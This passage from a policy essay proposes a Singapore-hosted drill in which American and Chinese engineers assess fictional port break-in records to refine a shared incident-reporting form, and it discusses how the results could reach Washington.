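Singapore could test such a form with a drill. It could give American and Chinese engineers the records of a fictional break-in at a port and ask each group separately whether the cause was an accident or an attack. If the groups disagreed, they could work out which missing record would have settled the question and add it to the form. Engineers from a third country could play the port's staff and find out whether the alert gave enough detail to protect their systems.

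The two governments could hold this drill without Singapore, and they might prefer to if the records came from real incidents. If the records were invented, the governments would reveal little by letting a host run the drill, and companies and other countries could join. The form would still be useless unless both governments adopted it. Because American federal officials do not attend Singapore's exchanges, the result would have to reach Washington through the companies or through the International Network, where Singapore already works with CAISI.
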